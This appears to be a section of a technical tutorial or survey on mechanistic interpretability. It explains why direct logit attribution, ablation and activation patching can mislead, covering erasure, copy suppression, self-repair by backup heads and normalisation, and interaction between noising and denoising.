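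The direct contribution of 2.0 may be unrelated to the answer. A head one layer later may use $b$ as its input, and $b$ would still have some direct contribution because almost any vector overlaps a little with the difference between two unembedding columns.

Only ablating the writer exposes the false positive, because it shows that the eraser removes most of the writer's contribution anyway. Ablating the eraser leaves $b$ in the stream and raises the logit difference by 1.8. The eraser's total effect therefore matches its DLA, and it looks harmful by both measures.

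### An erased head in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented a case in GELU-4L, a small research model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. To track a written vector through the network, they used the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

where $b$ is the writer's output. If $a$ is the stream at some later point, a ratio of 1 means that $b$ is still fully present, and 0 means that the stream contains nothing along it. If $a$ is another component's output, a ratio of −1 means that this component removes all of $b$.

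Of all the components measured on 300 random samples of the training data, L0H2 (head 2 of layer 0) was the clearest case. Its ratio rose to about 1 once the head had written, stayed there until the end of layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output. Their combined ratio had a median of −0.907, so in the median case they removed about 91% of that output. The quartiles were −1.128 and −0.700, so in at least a quarter of cases they removed more than L0H2 had written.

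The layer 2 heads write in the opposite direction to L0H2, but they might write the same vector whatever L0H2 outputs. To test whether they respond to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the stream that these heads use to compute their values, and changed nothing else. The ratio after layer 2's attention then stayed at 0.91, and the individual heads' ratios went to nearly zero. About 85% of the erasure in that layer therefore depends on the heads reading L0H2's output through their values.

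This is good evidence that one component writes a vector and others remove it. The study did not test whether layer 1 uses the vector before it is removed, or whether later components reuse the freed space, so the experiment does not fully support the memory-management explanation.

One test of how erasure affects DLA used the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position of 30 training samples. L0H2's contribution to this difference had a correlation of −0.70 with the contribution of the erasing heads, counting only the part of those heads' output that depended on L0H2. The fitted slope was −0.61, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. The 91% figure covers the whole vector and everything the six heads write against it, whereas the 61% covers only the vector's projection on particular token pairs and the part of the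 erasure that runs through the values.

### Prompts that make DLA misleading

Janiak and colleagues then looked for tokens whose unembedding directions align with L0H2's output, and wrote prompts that the model would naturally complete with those tokens.

| Prompt | Top two predictions | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom", "top" | 1.07 |
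| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State", "University" | 1.89 |
| The first lines of a Python class, ending in "def" | "__", "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church", "church" | 0.94 |

DLA gives L0H2 a sizeable positive score on all four prompts, but this score does not depend on the head computing that the opposite of "top" is "bottom". Replacing the head's input with unrelated text of the same length, 300 times per prompt, did not change its score. The same test greatly changed the score of the head with the highest DLA for each prompt.

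The replacement test shows that L0H2's score does not depend on the prompt's content, but it does not measure whether later components erase what the head writes. A head that wrote a constant vector would keep its score under the test even if no later component removed the vector and it reached the logits. The evidence that L0H2's contribution is also erased comes from the projection ratios. The study does not report L0H2's total effect on the four prompts, which would have shown directly how much of its contribution reaches the logits.

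Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging DLA over prompts with different right answers, so that a constant contribution cancels out. This would catch L0H2, but not a writer whose output varies with the right answer and still disappears in later layers. That case requires their other recommendation, combining DLA with activation patching.

### Copy suppression

Some late heads remove a prediction rather than an early intermediate result. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall and colleagues, 2023) describes one such head, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. When earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to that appearance and lowers the token's logit.

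Copy suppression works differently from the erasure in GELU-4L. The erasing heads in GELU-4L read the unwanted vector through their values and write back its negative. In a copy suppression head, the existing prediction enters through the query and determines where the head attends. The head's output comes from the attended position, so the head can only suppress tokens that appear in the text.

In the prompt about Mary and John, the name movers write "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10 then directly lower its logit, so both have a clearly negative DLA for the right answer. To test where this effect comes from, McDougall and colleagues replaced what the two heads receive from the name movers with activations from prompts containing three unrelated names. They then measured how much more each head attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". The difference was just 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006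 for head 11.10.

A head that copies names with a minus sign contributes roughly

$$-k\,(a_{\text{Mary}} - a_{\text{John}})$$

to the logit difference, where $k$ is a positive constant and the two $a$'s are its attention weights on the names. Once the name movers' signal is gone, the bracket is close to zero and so is the contribution. The negative scores are therefore a response to the name movers. They do not mean that the two heads have found some separate reason in the sentence to doubt "Mary", and if the name movers had written "John", the same mechanism would have lowered "John".

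*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) calls heads 10.7 and 11.10 "detrimental" because they consistently reduce the logit confidence in the correct answer. The label is accurate for their direct contribution on these prompts, but it reveals little about their general function. A head that reduces copying will lower the correct answer's logit whenever copying would give the correct answer.

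Suppressing a repeated name helps when copying it would give the wrong answer. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed Pythia models through training on the same task and found a period in which the models predicted the repeated name over the correct one. At the lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model predicted the correct name in only 31.7% of cases. A set of heads already copied the repeated name to the output, and replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repetition raised the logit difference by 0.80. The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model gave it less than 1% of its attention at that stage. Transplanting this head's final parameters into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the logit difference's total improvement over training, depending on model size (160 million to 1 billion parameters).

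The Pythia head increases the logit difference because it lowers the logit of the wrong name. The order in which the heads develop is consistent with a response to copying, but a head that develops later does not necessarily read the output of those that developed before it.

*Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a 2025 reproducibility study, similarly suggests that when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, the heads that favour the true answer seem to suppress copying in general rather than the false claim specifically. Such a head would look like a source of factual knowledge when measured by the logit difference between the true and false answers, even if it stores no facts.

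### Does erasure occur in larger and newer models?

Janiak and colleagues warn that they studied only one head in one model, the four-layer GELU-4L. Their result could be a quirk of a small network with a narrow residual stream. Evidence from larger models is mostly against this explanation, but some of it concerns related behaviours rather than full erasure.

Neurons that remove information exist in much larger models. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined the OPT family, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and found neurons that respond to particular tokens and remove information about the current token from the stream. In the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, McGrath and colleagues found MLP layers that erase earlier components' output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traced this kind of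 MLP erasure to small sets of neurons that vary by prompt, so a fixed list of erasing neurons would miss much of it.

The weights of newer models point the same way. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what neurons read with what they write in 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. These models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the stream. Such a neuron adds

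$$g(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x)\,w_{out}$$

to the stream, where $g$ is a nonlinear function. If $w_{out}$ points opposite to $w_{in}$ and the gate is positive, the neuron reduces whatever the stream contains along $w_{in}$, whichever sign it has. In all 12 models, the median cosine between $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ was positive in the early layers and negative at the end. Late neurons thus tend towards removal. But weights alone do not reveal which component wrote the direction, how often the neuron fires, or whether the gate is positive when it does. When the gate is weakly negative, the same neuron adds to the direction instead.

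*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from newer models. It compares the outputs of whole layers over about 100,000 tokens and finds that adjacent layers partly oppose each other in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). The cosine between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4, whereas two random vectors in a 4,096-dimensional stream would almost never have a cosine below −0.1. The pattern is absent in Phi and in GPT-2, which is the older, small model.

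To check that the next layer responds to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's output up and down before it entered the next layer. The opposition grew and shrank almost linearly with the scaling. They also estimated how the next layer responds to small changes in each direction, and found that the correction is selective. Among the strongest directions of the earlier layer's output, many had a response near −1, which means the next layer removed them completely, while others had a response near 0.5 and came out stronger.

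The opposition is also weaker overall than in GELU-4L. If two adjacent layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 gives a projection ratio of −0.2, compared with −0.91 for L0H2. Because the opposition is mostly limited to the next layer, other components have hardly any time to use the vector first. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this idea. This process would differ from clearing memory after use, but it would affect DLA in the same way, since part of what a component writes is gone one layer later. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, so DLA scores are most suspect for early components.

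Other results limit how far this generalises. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examined a task about short-term and long-term preferences. The state of the residual stream suggested that late MLP layers suppress the decision, but patching the MLP outputs on 160 pairs of prompts did not support this. The MLP layers with large contributions reinforced what the attention heads had written. The test looked for a specific layer with a large negative effect, so it could have missed suppression spread thinly over many layers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume erasure wherever a prediction stops growing. McDougall and colleagues also found a head in another GPT-2-sized model that wrote less against the correct name after they ablated the name movers. Unlike heads 10.7 and 11.10, it attended equally to the correct name and the second mention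 of the repeated name.

Opposing writes are thus common in large models too. None of these studies counted how often such writes put a false positive at the top of a ranking. Erasure might also explain the low total effects of the top two components in Chinchilla 70B, but Lieberum and colleagues did not test for it.

### What a signed score still shows

When one component writes a signal and another erases it, their direct logit attribution (DLA) scores still add up to the pair's combined contribution to the logit difference. Grouping the two scores therefore removes the error, but discarding negative scores brings it back. If the scores are 2.0 and −1.8, a ranking that keeps only positive contributions counts 2.0, even though the pair adds only 0.2. Any percentage of the "total positive contribution" is inflated in the same way.

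The sign of a direct contribution also correctly shows which way the component's own output moves the answer on that prompt. No layer comes after the last MLP layer to erase its output.

A negative DLA score does not identify its cause, which can be real evidence against the token. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied attention heads that apply the rules of a number puzzle with rows, columns and boxes. One head attends to the digits already placed in the middle columns. When a digit is present in a column, the head's direct contribution lowers that digit's logit for every cell of the column and slightly raises it in the neighbouring columns. Mean ablation supported this interpretation, with suppression attributable to the head of 1.43 logits in its own columns and −0.17 in a control comparison. This head lowers a digit because the digit is already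 on the board, whereas head 10.7 lowers "Mary" because earlier heads have predicted it. DLA gives both heads a negative score, so distinguishing the two causes requires intervening on what the head reads.

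## Why does removing a component understate its importance?

Ablation identifies heads that a ranking by direct effect misses, such as A in the four-component model, and it shows that little of P's large contribution survives. But it can understate a component's importance, because a later component can compensate for the one removed.

Suppose the model has one more head, B, after N. B adds 0.2 to the logit difference when N is intact and 2.0 when N is ablated. The intact model's logit difference is now 3.9. Ablating N removes 3.0, but B adds 1.8 more, so the logit difference falls by only 1.2. N therefore has a direct effect of 3.0, an indirect effect of −1.8 and a total effect of 1.2. Ablating A reduces N's contribution to 0.5. If that is enough to keep B at 0.2, A's total effect is still 2.6, and A ranks above N even though N directly contributes most of the logit difference.

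B looks negligible in the intact model, where its direct and total effects are both 0.2. But ablating N and B together has an effect of 3.2, while the sum of their separate total effects is only 1.4.

Rushing and Nanda give the usual measure of self-repair. In the signs used here, it is

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect},$$

which is 1.8 for N. With the final scale held fixed, this is the indirect effect with its sign reversed. The definition covers any later change that offsets the loss. P also has a self-repair of 1.4, although nothing replaces it, because E stops erasing what P no longer writes.

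The size of the gap therefore doesn't show whether a component was replaced or erased. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals some input $u$. If $f$ is always $-x$, then $y$ is always 0 and $x$ never affects the output. If $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, then $y$ is always $u$, and $x$ supplies that value until it is removed. Removing $x$ has a total effect of zero in both cases.

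### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while checking whether they had missed any name mover heads. When they knocked out all three known heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched the damaged model for heads with a direct effect on the logits and found others, which they called backup name movers.

They chose the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the knockout and looked at what these heads do in the intact model. Four closely resemble name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. One mostly attends to the first mention of the repeated name and copies that, and another seems to copy the subjects of clauses. The eight heads therefore have no common function before the knockout, and "backup" describes only what they do after it.

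Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same heads again. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise matters, the researchers removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct contribution, so other parts of the model must offset some of what the backups add.

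Ranking heads by ordinary ablation identifies backup heads only slightly better than chance. Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by the probability that it places a random backup head above a random other head, so a chance ranking scores 0.5. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model scored 0.60. Their own method ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It scored 0.94, but it requires knowing the name movers beforehand.

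The response also depends on which heads are missing. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how far they shifted the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the score fell to 0.40, so these eight heads do not just react to any damage.

### Direct and total effects by layer

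McGrath and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of the two effects a year after the discovery of the backup heads. They studied the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which has 32 layers, on 1,209 factual prompts. A typical prompt is about which sport a named person plays. The team resample-ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn, at the last token position, and measured the logit of the model's top prediction minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

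For most layers and prompts, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect, even though removing the layer also takes away input that later layers need. The two effects were only weakly correlated outside the late layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, and the last layers had hardly any effect except the direct one.

To find out what happens in between, McGrath and colleagues added up how much the direct contributions of all later layers change. They call this the compensatory effect. In the notation of the earlier formulas, with $v$ now giving the centred logit of the top prediction, it is

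$$\mathrm{CE}_k = \sum_{j>k} \left(v\cdot c_j' - v\cdot c_j\right),$$

where $c_j$ is what layer $j$ writes originally and $c_j'$ what it writes after the ablation of layer $k$. The sum includes the MLP layer that directly follows an ablated attention layer.

For each ablated attention layer, the researchers fitted a straight line relating its direct effect on a prompt to the compensatory effect. The fit was closest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance, so the size of the lost contribution almost determines the size of the response. The share of the loss that is restored depends on the slope of the line, which was below 1 at every layer past layer 13. At the middle layers, where compensation is strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer with a direct effect of 2.0 would then have a total effect of about 0.6.

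The compensatory effect has two parts. First, in the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, one later attention layer contributes more towards the answer, while the other attention layers hardly change. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Second, late MLP layers that had been lowering the top prediction lower it less. Attention accounts for more of the response to early ablations, but MLP layers account for almost all of the response to ablating layer 23. Layer 23, where the repair is most predictable, is therefore mostly a case of reduced erasure, like P and E, rather than replacement, like N and B.

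### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer takes out many heads at once, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated one head at a time on samples from the Pile. They used one million tokens for Pythia-1B and up to one million for other models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, and measured the logit of the actual next token. Most heads do little on most tokens, so they compared models using, for each head, the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest.

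In all these models, later components partly compensated for the loss of many late-layer heads. The amount of compensation varied greatly between heads, and even more between tokens for the same head. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without a head that had been helping. Head L20H14 in Pythia-410M often had a considerable direct effect, but this had no clear relation to the effect of removing it.

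Rushing and Nanda consider this less damaging for circuit analysis than it might seem, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still rank at the top after losing a fraction of their measured effect. That is reasonable for a search that only sorts heads into important and unimportant ones. But the order within the list can still be wrong, because the fraction lost differs from head to head. The argument also fails where repair is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers.

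### Repair by the final normalisation

Some of this repair requires no later component. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP in each layer read the same input, so only the final normalisation comes after the heads in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for these heads too.

The reason is the same change of scale that causes the error in DLA. Let $\ell$ be the right token's original logit, $D$ the head's direct effect at the original scale, and $S$ and $S'$ the scales by which the model divides before and after the ablation. With a fixed scale, the new logit would be $\ell - D$, but the model produces $\ell' = \frac{S}{S'}(\ell - D)$. The self-repair is the difference between the two:

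$$D - (\ell - \ell') = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\ell - D).$$

Rushing and Nanda write the same result as a sum of two terms, one for the existing logit and one for the head's direct effect. The repair is positive when the ablation shrinks the scale and the remaining logit is positive. Components that support the same prediction tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually reduces the norm of the residual stream. The model then divides what remains by a smaller scale.

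A small fall in the scale can repair a sizable part of the lost direct effect. If the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the scale falls by 2%, the repair is about 0.19, or 38% of the direct effect. On the tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the scale fell in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer could raise the right token's logit even when the head's direct effect had been positive.

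It is uncertain how much self-repair comes from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda's summary says it may account for 30%, but they calculated this number by dividing by the head's direct effect, not by the total repair. If normalisation restores 30% of a direct effect and later components restore another 30%, normalisation accounts for half of the repair. They also capped each token's value between 0 and 100% before averaging, because the uncapped values were too extreme to use. They treat the number as a rough indication that the effect exists.

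Later measurements suggest that normalisation plays a smaller role. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed ten heads of GPT-2 XL that copy the right name in the indirect-object task. Copy suppression heads contributed 0.32 of the 0.97 logits of repair by suppressing less, and all other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scale fixed in GPT-2 small, about 80% of the growth in the backup heads' ablation effects remained, measured over the model's whole output distribution.

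The output measure may explain part of the difference for GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues used a logit difference, so $\ell$ in the formula becomes that difference, which is usually smaller than the logit itself. If the logit difference in the example above were 3.5, the same 2% change in scale would restore only 0.06.

### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda measured how much single neurons contribute to reduced erasure by ablating a late head in each of four models and ranking the neurons in the last MLP layer by how much of the lost direct effect each restored. In Llama-7B, the top neuron alone restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. In Pythia-160M, the top neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the head was ablated. They call this anti-erasure.

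For the Pythia-160M head, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens where the MLP layer repaired it most.

Sorting neurons by the size of their change also makes the top few look more decisive than they are. About 40% of the layer's neurons changed at least slightly, in both directions, and many of these changes cancelled out. The contributions of the strongest neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair. Anti-erasure explains some of the repair, but a list of the neurons that changed most does not account for the effects of the others.

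### Why would a model repair itself?

A trained model never loses an attention head in normal use, so the ability to replace one seems wasteful. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and was used to train GPT-2. A network trained this way would benefit from backups. But Chinchilla also compensated for removed components, and it was trained without any dropout. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the hypothesis, but it shows only that dropout is not necessary. Dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2, and neither study compared otherwise identical models trained with and without it.

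McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates might occasionally break a component by accident, which would act as a natural form of dropout and reward robustness. They did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda discuss an explanation in which repair is a by-product of the model's normal computation. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a current guess at the next token, and each layer updates that guess to reduce its error. Several heads could then do the same job. The earliest one does it and leaves a signal that the job is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead.

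Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. On ordinary text, the backup heads of GPT-2 small sometimes move names while the name movers are working. They also start doing so when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda added head L21H1's output to its own input. This reduced how much the head wrote towards the correct token, roughly in proportion to the amount added.

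However, other heads responded to their own output by writing more, which we would not expect if that output signaled that the job was done. Rushing and Nanda report, without a systematic test, that the model does not seem to repair the loss of previous-token or induction heads. The hypothesis might apply only to jobs that several layers can do, such as copying a name to the output. An S-inhibition head's job is different because the head relies on particular earlier heads and acts on particular later ones.

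### Does the repair exist before the ablation?

An ablated model contains combinations of activations that may never occur on real text. Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair could be a side effect of this, as the change of scale seems to be. Alternatively, the connections responsible for self-repair may always be active, and ablation only makes them visible.

Head B writes 0.2 with N present and 2.0 without it. B might be a spare that switches on when N fails, or it might always write less the more N writes. An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish these cases because it measures B only with N present and with N removed. Distinguishing them requires measuring B at intermediate values of N's output.

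Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured such values in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). The models judged whether a statement was true or false. In each model, the researchers identified one or two MLP neurons that carried over half of the effect on the verdict. They paired each true statement with a false version of it and set these core neurons to values between and beyond the two they normally take:

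$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta,$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two statements and $\Delta$ is the other statement's value minus the original one. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the other statement.

At each dose, they measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict. A unit was a neuron or another single direction in which a head or MLP layer writes. Between −1 and 1, the contributions followed a straight line,

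$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 units. It was negative for 52 of them, so those units contributed more as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at the half doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

Ahmad and colleagues' example units opposed the verdict in the intact model, and opposed it less as the signal weakened. E responds to P in the same way. On this account, self-repair is mostly a weakening of opposition that was already present in the intact model. Of the ten heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit that their intervention could reach, seven showed this kind of linear relationship, all with negative slopes.

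The straight line is good evidence against an abrupt switch within this range. It is weaker evidence about ordinary ablation, because setting a neuron to zero can move it far outside the range where the line holds, and the response flattened out beyond a dose of −1. The study also covered only one task at one token position, and the researchers chose the later units because they write words related to truth and falsehood, so the share of units with negative slopes does not generalize to the whole model.

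Several other results also suggest a gradual response. The backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute even before any ablation, and Gong and colleagues found that these heads' response grows as more of the three name movers are removed. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly oppose each other in ordinary text. When they removed a layer's output entirely from the next layer's input, the next layer wrote in the same direction as the missing output instead of against it, most strongly in early layers. The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent at 5% of training and had appeared between some middle layers by 21%. It cannot explain the backup heads, however, because it does not occur in GPT-2.

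Self-repair also occurs when components are impaired but still work. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten name-copying heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision. Such rounding is a common way to make models cheaper to run, but they deliberately did it badly. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54 because the rest of the model made up about two-thirds of the loss.

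### Model size

The same study suggests that ablation understates the importance of some heads more in small models than in large ones. Gupta and colleagues zero-ablated name-copying heads in six Pythia models on the indirect-object task and estimated the effect in each model of losing 0.5 logits of direct contribution.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression in the intact model | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
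| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Restored by the rest of the model | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Fall in the logit difference | −0.05 | 0.38 |

In the smallest model, removing the heads that write the right answer slightly raised the logit difference. A ranking by total effect would have classed these heads, as a group, as having no effect or even as harmful. In the largest model, the same ranking would have reflected their direct contribution much more closely. This is partly because the smallest model suppresses the copied name much more to begin with, so there is more suppression for the removal to release. Other heads also compensated less in the larger models. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in the OPT family.

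This does not establish that repair fades with size in general. When whole layers were ablated on factual prompts, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the lost logit at its middle layers. The trend also rests on one task and on Pythia and OPT, which are older models. In newer families, Gong and colleagues tested whether heads that become more important when others are removed help complete a description of how a model continues repeated text. These heads did better than random ones in all eight models tested besides GPT-2, but they beat the next most obvious candidates, each model's remaining induction heads, in only five.

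## Why do two ways of patching the same component give different rankings?

Noising and denoising use the same pair of prompts and swap the same component's output, but they can rank quite different components at the top. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, June 2026) traces this difference to interaction, meaning that how much a component matters can depend on what the rest of the model is doing. Noising runs the rest of the model on the clean prompt, while denoising runs it on the corrupted one.

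### Four runs and two gates

Let $Y_{11}$ be the logit difference on the clean prompt and $Y_{00}$ the logit difference on the corrupted prompt. $Y_{10}$ is the result of noising, where only the component has its corrupted value, and $Y_{01}$ is the result of denoising, where only the component has its clean value. Then

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}, \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}.$$

PIE stands for pure indirect effect, a term from causal inference for what denoising recovers. *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators* (2020), a paper from that field, defines it in much the same way: when the first mediator takes its treated value, the second keeps its untreated input but can still respond to the first. The interaction (INT) is the difference between the two effects:

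$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

All components share the same clean and corrupted runs, so measuring INT for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 290 runs per prompt pair, about twice as many as noising alone.

Suppose the output is 1 or 0 and depends on two signals, one from the component and one from the rest of the model. An OR gate outputs 1 if either signal is on, while an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are.

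| Gate | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{00}$ | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda used the same two gates to explain why noising and denoising give different results. They argued that redundant parts, such as backup heads, form OR gates, and that parts that depend on one another form AND gates. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) generalized the OR case, objecting that methods that change one thing at a time don't capture several causes that would each be sufficient alone.

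Heimersheim and Nanda also invented a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings, but denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation contains the result of everything before it, but restoring the head's output alone doesn't help because the neuron also needs "Peace". Denoising therefore tends to favour late components.

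INT turns this two-way distinction into a scale, with zero for signals that simply add. A real head can fall anywhere on it.

Denoising does not isolate the component any more than noising does, despite the word "pure" in "pure indirect effect" (PIE). In the formula for INT, NIE is the component's effect in the clean context and PIE is its effect in the corrupted context. If the corrupted prompt were the treatment and the clean one the baseline, denoising would be the measure that contains the interaction.

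### Why there is always a way around the component

The two signals can only interact if something reaches the later layers without passing through the component. This always happens in a transformer, because a head adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing the stream. Everything that earlier layers wrote therefore bypasses the head, as do the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Patching the head leaves this bypassing signal unchanged, and later components read the sum of that signal and the head's patched output.

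Let $z$ be the stream just after the component on the corrupted prompt, and let $\Psi$ give the logit difference as a function of that stream. Changing the prompt from corrupted to clean changes the component's output by $\delta_M$ and the bypass by $\delta_B$. The four runs are then the corners of a parallelogram:

$$Y_{00} = \Psi(z), \quad Y_{01} = \Psi(z+\delta_M), \quad Y_{10} = \Psi(z+\delta_B), \quad Y_{11} = \Psi(z+\delta_M+\delta_B).$$

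INT is the amount by which the effect of adding $\delta_M$ changes when one also adds $\delta_B$. If $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram, then

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert,$$

where the maximum is the largest curvature anywhere in the parallelogram. The interaction can therefore be no larger than the two changes multiplied by the curvature. It vanishes if either change is zero, or if the two changes have additive effects on the output, as they do when the later computation is linear. Being linear in separate pieces is not enough. A neuron that outputs zero until two inputs are both present, and then rises in a straight line, still acts as an AND gate.

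The values for GPT-2 small fit this well. Only one MLP layer and the final normalisation come after the heads of the last layer, so little remains that could make the output nonlinear. The three circuit heads in that layer have an INT of about 0.02 or less, while one head two layers earlier has an INT of −2.28. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the patched values of six heads gradually away from their clean values, and INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

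### Two sums for the same measurement

A component's direct and indirect effects add up exactly to its total effect when the final scale is fixed. This does not conflict with the existence of interaction, because the two statements concern different changes. The exact sum concerns replacing one component's output on one prompt. Interaction concerns changing the whole prompt, which alters both the component and everything around it:

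$$Y_{11} - Y_{00} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{PDE} + \mathrm{INT}.$$

PDE, the pure direct effect, is $Y_{10}-Y_{00}$, the effect of changing everything except the component.

The four-component model shows how the two sums relate. As before, suppose that no component writes anything on the contrasting prompt, but that N writes 0.4 there if we patch in A's clean output. The last row adds the backup head B, which also writes nothing on that prompt.

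| Component | Direct + indirect | PIE + INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 + 2.5 | 0.5 + 2.1 | 2.6 |
| P | 2.0 − 1.4 | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| N, with backup B | 3.0 − 1.8 | 3.0 − 1.8 | 1.2 |

Each row splits the same noising effect in two ways. One split is by route, into direct and indirect effects. The other is into PIE, the effect the component would have on the corrupted prompt, and INT, the amount the clean context adds.

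P has a large indirect effect but no interaction (INT), because E removes 70% of P's output on both prompts. N has an INT of −1.8, because B replaces N only on the clean prompt. Self-repair alone could not distinguish erasure from replacement. INT can in this model, but only because E responds the same way on both prompts.

B's NIE and PIE are both 0.2, the amount it writes on the clean prompt, so its INT is zero. A component's INT comes from what happens after it, so B's response appears in N's INT and not in its own. Denoising finds redundant components that are active together, but it does not find a backup that is nearly inactive until something else fails.

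### The choice of prompts

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. On subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural, the correlation was 0.989. On the indirect-object task with the ABC corruption, which uses three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small. On the "greater-than" task, in which the model has to name a later year, it was 0.517.

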